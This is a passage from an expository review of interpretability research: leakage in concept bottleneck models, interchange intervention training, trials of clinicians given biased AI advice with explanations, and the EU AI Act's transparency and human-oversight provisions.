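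Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for such leakage by training knee networks with only one concept each. The joint networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predictions from the true values of the same concepts had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The single unit must therefore have carried other information about the grade. In their heat maps, a bird's "wing" concept also depended on the whole bird, but this is weaker evidence because such maps are unreliable.

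Independent training, which they suggested might solve the problem, does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the first part to detect handwritten fours and fives, without showing it the task and using images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to judge from these two concept values whether a digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have done no better than guessing. The predicted probability of a four depends on how much a digit resembles a four, which helps to identify the digit.

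In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had concept units for only two of them. Predictions from the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 by encoding information about the third in the units for the other two.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network stores the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept because this helps it predict "male".

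### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that this usually lowers accuracy and that irrelevant concepts can still leak. Another remedy is to add unnamed units for whatever the concept list lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the named units still leaked, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the answer then no longer depends on understandable concepts.

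Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual loss requires each unit to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information too. They add a penalty that pulls the unit towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. To measure leakage of other information, they calculate how much of the uncertainty about features outside the concept list the hidden layer removes, beyond what the true concepts already explain.

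| Images | Leakage without penalty | Leakage with strongest penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the simple objects, accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts reveal little about an object's shape, which the model had to predict, and the ordinary bottleneck had relied almost entirely on leakage. The result for everyday photographs casts more doubt on the penalty, which lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. It did make corrections more dependable, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its errors. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, with a related penalty, accuracy rose with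 each further group of corrected concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A network with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%, and people could still correct it. An additional training loss taught this network to use corrections by penalizing errors in its answer after all the named concepts were set to their true values.

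Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two networks. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that the leaky network uses its named concepts sensibly. But 500 small weights can add up, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they do, so someone who reads only the named concepts would miss much of what decides the answer.

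Researchers also need to check their measures of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two leakage scores, one for information about the answer and one for information about other concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

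### Concepts without human labels, and language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer systems have a language model propose the concepts and another model score how well each fits an image. This can make leakage worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by retraining networks with concept labels shuffled between images and found that a well-known label-free design leaked strongly.

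*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that fits an unlabelled bottleneck to the outputs of an opaque teacher. It warns that a compact, readable bottleneck doesn't prove the teacher is free of faults. An automated agent names the concepts, so it also recommends that people review the names before using them for important decisions.

Other systems put ordinary language in the bottleneck. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a frozen language model to predict the answer from concepts, so users can add, remove or correct concepts in words. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies each image from its caption alone. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes most often misclassified. But the added concept was always the top one for the correct class, which comes close to supplying the answer, so a person who only described what was visible might raise accuracy much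 less.

Language models are harder to build this way because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a bottleneck may discard information that its predefined concepts don't capture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, whose concept layer has more than 100,000 concepts, and sets a goal of millions. A longer list should leave out less, but no one could check all of it for each answer.

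### Training hidden units to play a set role

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents interchange intervention training, which builds activation patching into the training loss. The researchers write a simple causal model of the task and assign each of the model's intermediate variables to a group of hidden units. They then copy those units' activations from one run of the network into another, make the same swap in the causal model, and train the network to match the causal model's new output.

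The smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It gets all four inputs right. But if h1 is supposed to represent x1, copying h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should give "true". The sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". One training step on a swap like this corrected all such errors.

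In a larger test, the network was given a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The multi-task version had extra heads that were trained to identify each digit from its assigned units. The test images put digits in positions where they had not appeared as answers during training.

| Training | Correct answers | Swaps with the correct result |
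|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange intervention | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |

Multi-task training encourages a layer to make information decodable but doesn't require the network to use it. Here, it achieved nothing on its own. The gain from interchange training depended on swaps between different positions in the grid. Without these swaps, accuracy was 0.1%, so much of the benefit probably came from showing the network the missing combinations, which the extra images also did.

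An experiment with BERT gives better evidence that the method changes how a network works inside. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how two artificial sentences were logically related. With extra training examples, it answered perfectly, but few swaps had the right effect. With interchange training, its answers were nearly perfect and nearly all swaps had the right effect, as long as the assigned units were in layer 6 or later. The method therefore works on a pretrained network if somebody can write down the causal model first.

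### Shared embeddings across many tasks

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Interpretable Multi-task Learning with Shared Variable Embeddings*, place far fewer constraints on the network. They trained one network on 121 unrelated datasets whose inputs are measurements such as the energy of a sound or the shape of a leaf. The network represents each input variable as a weighted mixture of 128 learned vectors that all the tasks share. Accuracy was 81.5% with or without sharing, and 81.9% in a version that used fewer vectors per variable.

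Nobody chose what the vectors stand for, so the researchers had to find out afterwards. They picked a vector at random and looked up the subject areas of the five variables most similar to it. In one case, all five came from physics and chemistry, and from different datasets. Most of the five variables shared a subject area in three of five trials with the basic version, but in only one of five with the more accurate version. The researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but five trials per version can hardly establish one. They also didn't alter a vector to see the effect, so this is a much weaker kind of explanation than a concept that people can correct.

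### When a reused backbone is already available

An engineer can add a concept layer to a good backbone without retraining it. Bogani and colleagues froze their backbone and trained one small classifier per concept. Training the backbone on the concepts as well can make them easier to read. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks predicted bird concepts with about 3% error, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. A bottleneck also gives people a clear way to correct the concepts it predicts, which a probe does not.

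But a concept layer doesn't explain the layers below it. A "bone spur" unit could rely on a shortcut, just as some pneumothorax detectors relied on chest drains. A radiologist can override the unit in the cases they check, but it will keep making the same mistake in the others. Someone also has to choose and label the concepts, and Bogani and colleagues' results suggest that many users will never correct them.

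The case for a bottleneck is strongest for tasks like grading arthritis, where experts already judge by a short list of features and a person reviews each result. It is much weaker for a general-purpose language model. Engineers can check whether their list of concepts is adequate by training the output part on the true concept values and measuring how well it predicts the answer. For the ten knee concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues found an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 when the network had to predict the concepts itself. Most of that larger error came from recognising the concepts, a step a radiologist can correct.

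## Clinicians and other overseers who are shown explanations

A doctor who uses a network's advice has to notice when it is wrong, understand why, and decide what to do instead. For example, a network might report pneumonia in an 85-year-old patient mainly because the patient's low bone density indicates old age.

To notice the error, the doctor needs only a warning that tends to appear when the network is wrong. This warning may come from their own reading of the X-ray or from a low confidence score. A probe can also provide it, as long as the relevant information can be decoded from the hidden layers.

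To know why the network is wrong, the doctor needs evidence that bone density affects its output. Editing the bones in the image and running the network again can provide that evidence. The mechanism matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the network than to a doctor with one patient.

An explanation of the network's error doesn't give the doctor the right diagnosis, which the doctor needs to decide what to do instead. For example, the doctor can't tell whether the patient has heart failure just from learning that the network relied on the bones. Whether an explanation reaches the fourth grade, where a person can act on it, therefore depends on what that person already knows. A concept bottleneck helps here because it computes a new answer when someone corrects a concept, but most medical networks don't have one.

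### A trial with deliberately biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Their 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

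Two cases included no AI advice and served as a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| AI advice | Explanation | Change from baseline (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
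| None | None | – | 73.0% |
| Standard | No | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | 63.9% |

With biased advice, explanations recovered about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not rule out a benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. The 1.5 points that explanations added to standard advice are also well within the margin of error.

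The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heat maps often fail because they misrepresent the network, but here the clinicians had a usable warning and mostly didn't benefit from it. One possible reason is that a heat map shows where the network found something but not what it found, so a bright patch over a rib can look as if it refers to the lung behind it.

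These were written cases, and six predictions are too few to learn how a model tends to behave, so clinicians who use one every day might do better. But the biases the researchers introduced were crude, and a subtler fault would probably be harder to spot.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) was a smaller experiment on what doctors do when the advice seems wrong. Nineteen intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for the next hour, and could revise the prescription after seeing a sometimes unsafe AI recommendation with several kinds of explanation.

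The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look longer at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. They apparently noticed that something was odd but didn't use the explanation to find out why. The usefulness they reported for an explanation also didn't correlate with how long they looked at it, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask physicians for their opinion.

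### Better judgement or more reliance

An explanation can raise clinicians' accuracy simply by making an AI's advice more persuasive. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases on their own, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The table shows the clinicians' accuracy when they follow the AI to different degrees and otherwise use their own judgement.

| How often clinicians follow the AI | AI right in 80% of cases | AI right in 20% of cases |
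|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 45% |
| 60% of the time | 76% | 40% |
| 60% when it is right, 30% when it is wrong | 80% | 57% |

An explanation that makes people follow the AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong (second row), looks helpful in a trial with a good model but does harm with a bad one. Only the third row shows better oversight. Trials therefore have to include wrong advice, and many don't separately test how people respond to it.

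*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. Because the order was fixed, practice may account for some of the gains.

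The review's most positive result comes from a study of 118 people who weren't medical experts. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the network to give a different answer, scored higher than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The study compares the explanations fairly, but it doesn't show that any of them improves a diagnosis, and more trust is a doubtful benefit if the network is wrong.

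Bogani and colleagues' test of editable concepts and Adebayo and colleagues' study of faulty dog classifiers, both described in earlier sections, come closer to showing better oversight. In the dog study, a test for a named concept helped participants who had been warned. Participants in both studies had a specific claim to check, such as the colour of a wing, and could check it by looking at the picture, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial had to work out from a map what the claim was.

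A 2026 study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, included a useful check on whether explanations merely persuade clinicians. Clinicians chose a dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, then saw an explanation as well. In ten cases the researchers secretly replaced the real explanation with a false one, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. If clinicians respond to false explanations as they do to real ones, the content isn't helping them. But the benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so an explanation can score well partly by being reassuring. Ten cases are also too few for a precise answer.

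### Carrying an explanation over to a second task

People who oversee a multi-task network have to understand more than one output. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied whether people's understanding of one task carries over to a related one. They trained one network to predict the risks of diabetes and heart disease, and another to predict the levels of two sizes of particle in polluted air.

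They approximated each output by a weighted sum of the inputs, measured from their averages:

score = average score + Σ weight × (value − average value)

The transferable explanation gives each factor a weight for the first task and a scale that converts that weight into the one for the second task. Going from predicting diabetes to predicting heart disease, for example, body mass index keeps about the same weight, the weight for age is multiplied by 1.6, and the weight for blood sugar is divided by 5.1 and changes sign. Fitting penalises scales other than 1, so that people have fewer differences to remember.

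The negative weight in the blood sugar example could also mislead people. High blood sugar generally goes with a higher risk of heart disease, so the weight probably reflects the data or the overlap between inputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading weights lead to misleading transfers, which people without medical knowledge would have no reason to question.

In the main experiment, 400 online participants learned the first task with an explanation. For the second task, each saw either no explanation, the first task's explanation, a separate explanation for the second task, or the transferable version. Participants worked through 20 cases each and then tried to recall the weights. In the table, F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only p values up to 0.0205 count as significant.

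| Measure | Air pollution | Health risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the explained score, both tasks together | F = 5.4, p = 0.0016 | F = 2.5, not significant |
| Recalling the second task's weights | F = 6.0, p < 0.0001 | F = 14.4, p < 0.0001 |
| Judging how much a weight differs between tasks | F = 15.9, p < 0.0001 | F = 11.0, p < 0.0001 |
| Judging whether an input's effect reverses | F = 4.1, p = 0.0081 | F = 14.4, p < 0.0001 |
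| Rated helpfulness for the second task | F = 4.7, p = 0.0036 | F = 1.4, not significant |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the transferable explanation helped most. The tests in the table show only whether the groups differed at all, so some of these results could arise because any explanation is better than none. The transferable version's advantage is clearest for judging how much a weight differs between tasks, which is the least surprising result because its screen displays exactly those ratios. For health risks, the benefit for prediction depended on the task (p = 0.0005 for the interaction), although the overall effect was not significant.

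Participants predicted the score far better with an explanation on the screen than before they saw one (F = 397.9 for air pollution and 155.7 for health), probably because they were reading much of the answer from the display.

A second experiment, with 222 people, kept the task the same but changed the inputs, for instance by replacing body mass index and high blood pressure with weight and height. For health risks, people who saw a map between the two sets of inputs were no better at predicting the score or recalling the weights than people who saw a separate explanation. In preliminary interviews, six of the eleven students who used the map found it clear, but a nursing student was among those who didn't understand it.

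So some understanding carries over, at least for motivated people who are comfortable with numbers. In the interviews, though, students who had no explanation for the second task tended to carry over too much, applying the first task's weights to it.

The study's main limitation for oversight is that it compared people's predictions with the weighted sum, which only approximates the network, and didn't test whether they could tell when the network was wrong. The weights also describe inputs and outputs, so participants learned nothing about the hidden layers that the two tasks share.

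### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Three articles concern explanation in the current text, which was amended in July 2026 and is published by the European Commission.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

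Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly with the tools available. They must also be able to override the system, stop it with a button or something similar, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

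Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer of a high-risk system explain a decision based on the system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision in a clear and meaningful way. The right is limited to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and covers most of them.

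None of these articles mentions hidden layers. The closest wording is in Recital 72, which states that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties. The recital also describes instructions for use that cover the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, which a provider could write without examining a hidden layer.

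But an explanation has to be true, which may require more evidence than the articles suggest. If a bank tells an applicant that low income was a main element of a refusal, but the network ignores income, the explanation is clear but false. The bank can check whether the network uses income by changing the applicant's income and running the network again. The law therefore seems to require evidence that an input affects the decision, but not an account of the hidden layers.

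A ruling on the EU's data protection law supports the same conclusion. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone refused a contract on the basis of an automated credit score must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not reveal the algorithm. The judgment suggests that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

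BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants Article 86 to meet a similar standard, with explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, expects the article to have limited practical effect because it covers few systems and overlaps with the older data protection right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

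### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amending law's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

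Medical devices fall under Annex I, so a chest X-ray classifier that is high-risk on that basis has until August 2028 to comply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already provide equivalent protection, and Articles 13 and 14 may then apply only in part. Models already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

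Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anybody can rely on the right before then. A patient whose doctor followed a faulty X-ray classifier would usually not have this right, because the classifier is high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III.

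The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and explain them. This power could cover more of a network's internal workings than Articles 13 and 14 do. But companies can only provide explanations they have, and nobody has a full explanation of most large networks.

### Tested performance and the power to stop

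Many people who deploy AI would say the law is right not to require more, because it matters more that a system performs well in tests and that somebody can stop it. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that succeeded in trials before anyone knew how they worked. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, none of which is about the inside of the model. They include whether the researchers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable.

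Physicians may not need explanations to work well with an AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared ways to divide the reading of chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, between a model and physicians. The model was more accurate on easy images, and physicians were more accurate on difficult ones. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were also generally better than the physicians' estimates of theirs. In one strategy, the model read every image first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, who did not need to know how it had judged the rest. This strategy performed better than either the model or physicians alone.

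This is a strong argument for testing, but a weaker one for relying on the power to stop the system. Every clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could ignore the AI, yet their accuracy still fell by 11 points when its advice was biased. An override helps only if someone notices that it is needed. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since in Adebayo and colleagues' study, warning people about false signals was not enough with most kinds of explanation.

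Tests can miss faults too. The COVID-19 classifiers showed that testing at a second hospital may not reveal a shortcut that exists at both. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was one of the strong predictors. The model could pass every test on existing records and then fail if a hospital changed its visiting arrangements. Examining which features the model relied on revealed this problem.

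That kind of examination is easier before deployment than during patient care, because a developer can compare thousands of predictions, repeat a test and change the data, while a doctor sees one prediction at a time. Even an accurate list of the features behind that prediction may not reveal an error. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) points out that the main contributors to right and wrong predictions can overlap. Age might be the top feature both in a correct diagnosis of pneumonia and in a false alarm. The checklist therefore recommends comparing how contributors are distributed across many correct and incorrect predictions.

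Explanations are therefore easier to justify for developers, auditors and people who investigate AI incidents than for clinicians in the middle of a decision. A plain statement of where the model tends to fail might help clinicians more than a heat map. A trial could test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same biased advice, one with explanations and the other with the model's error rates for similar patients.
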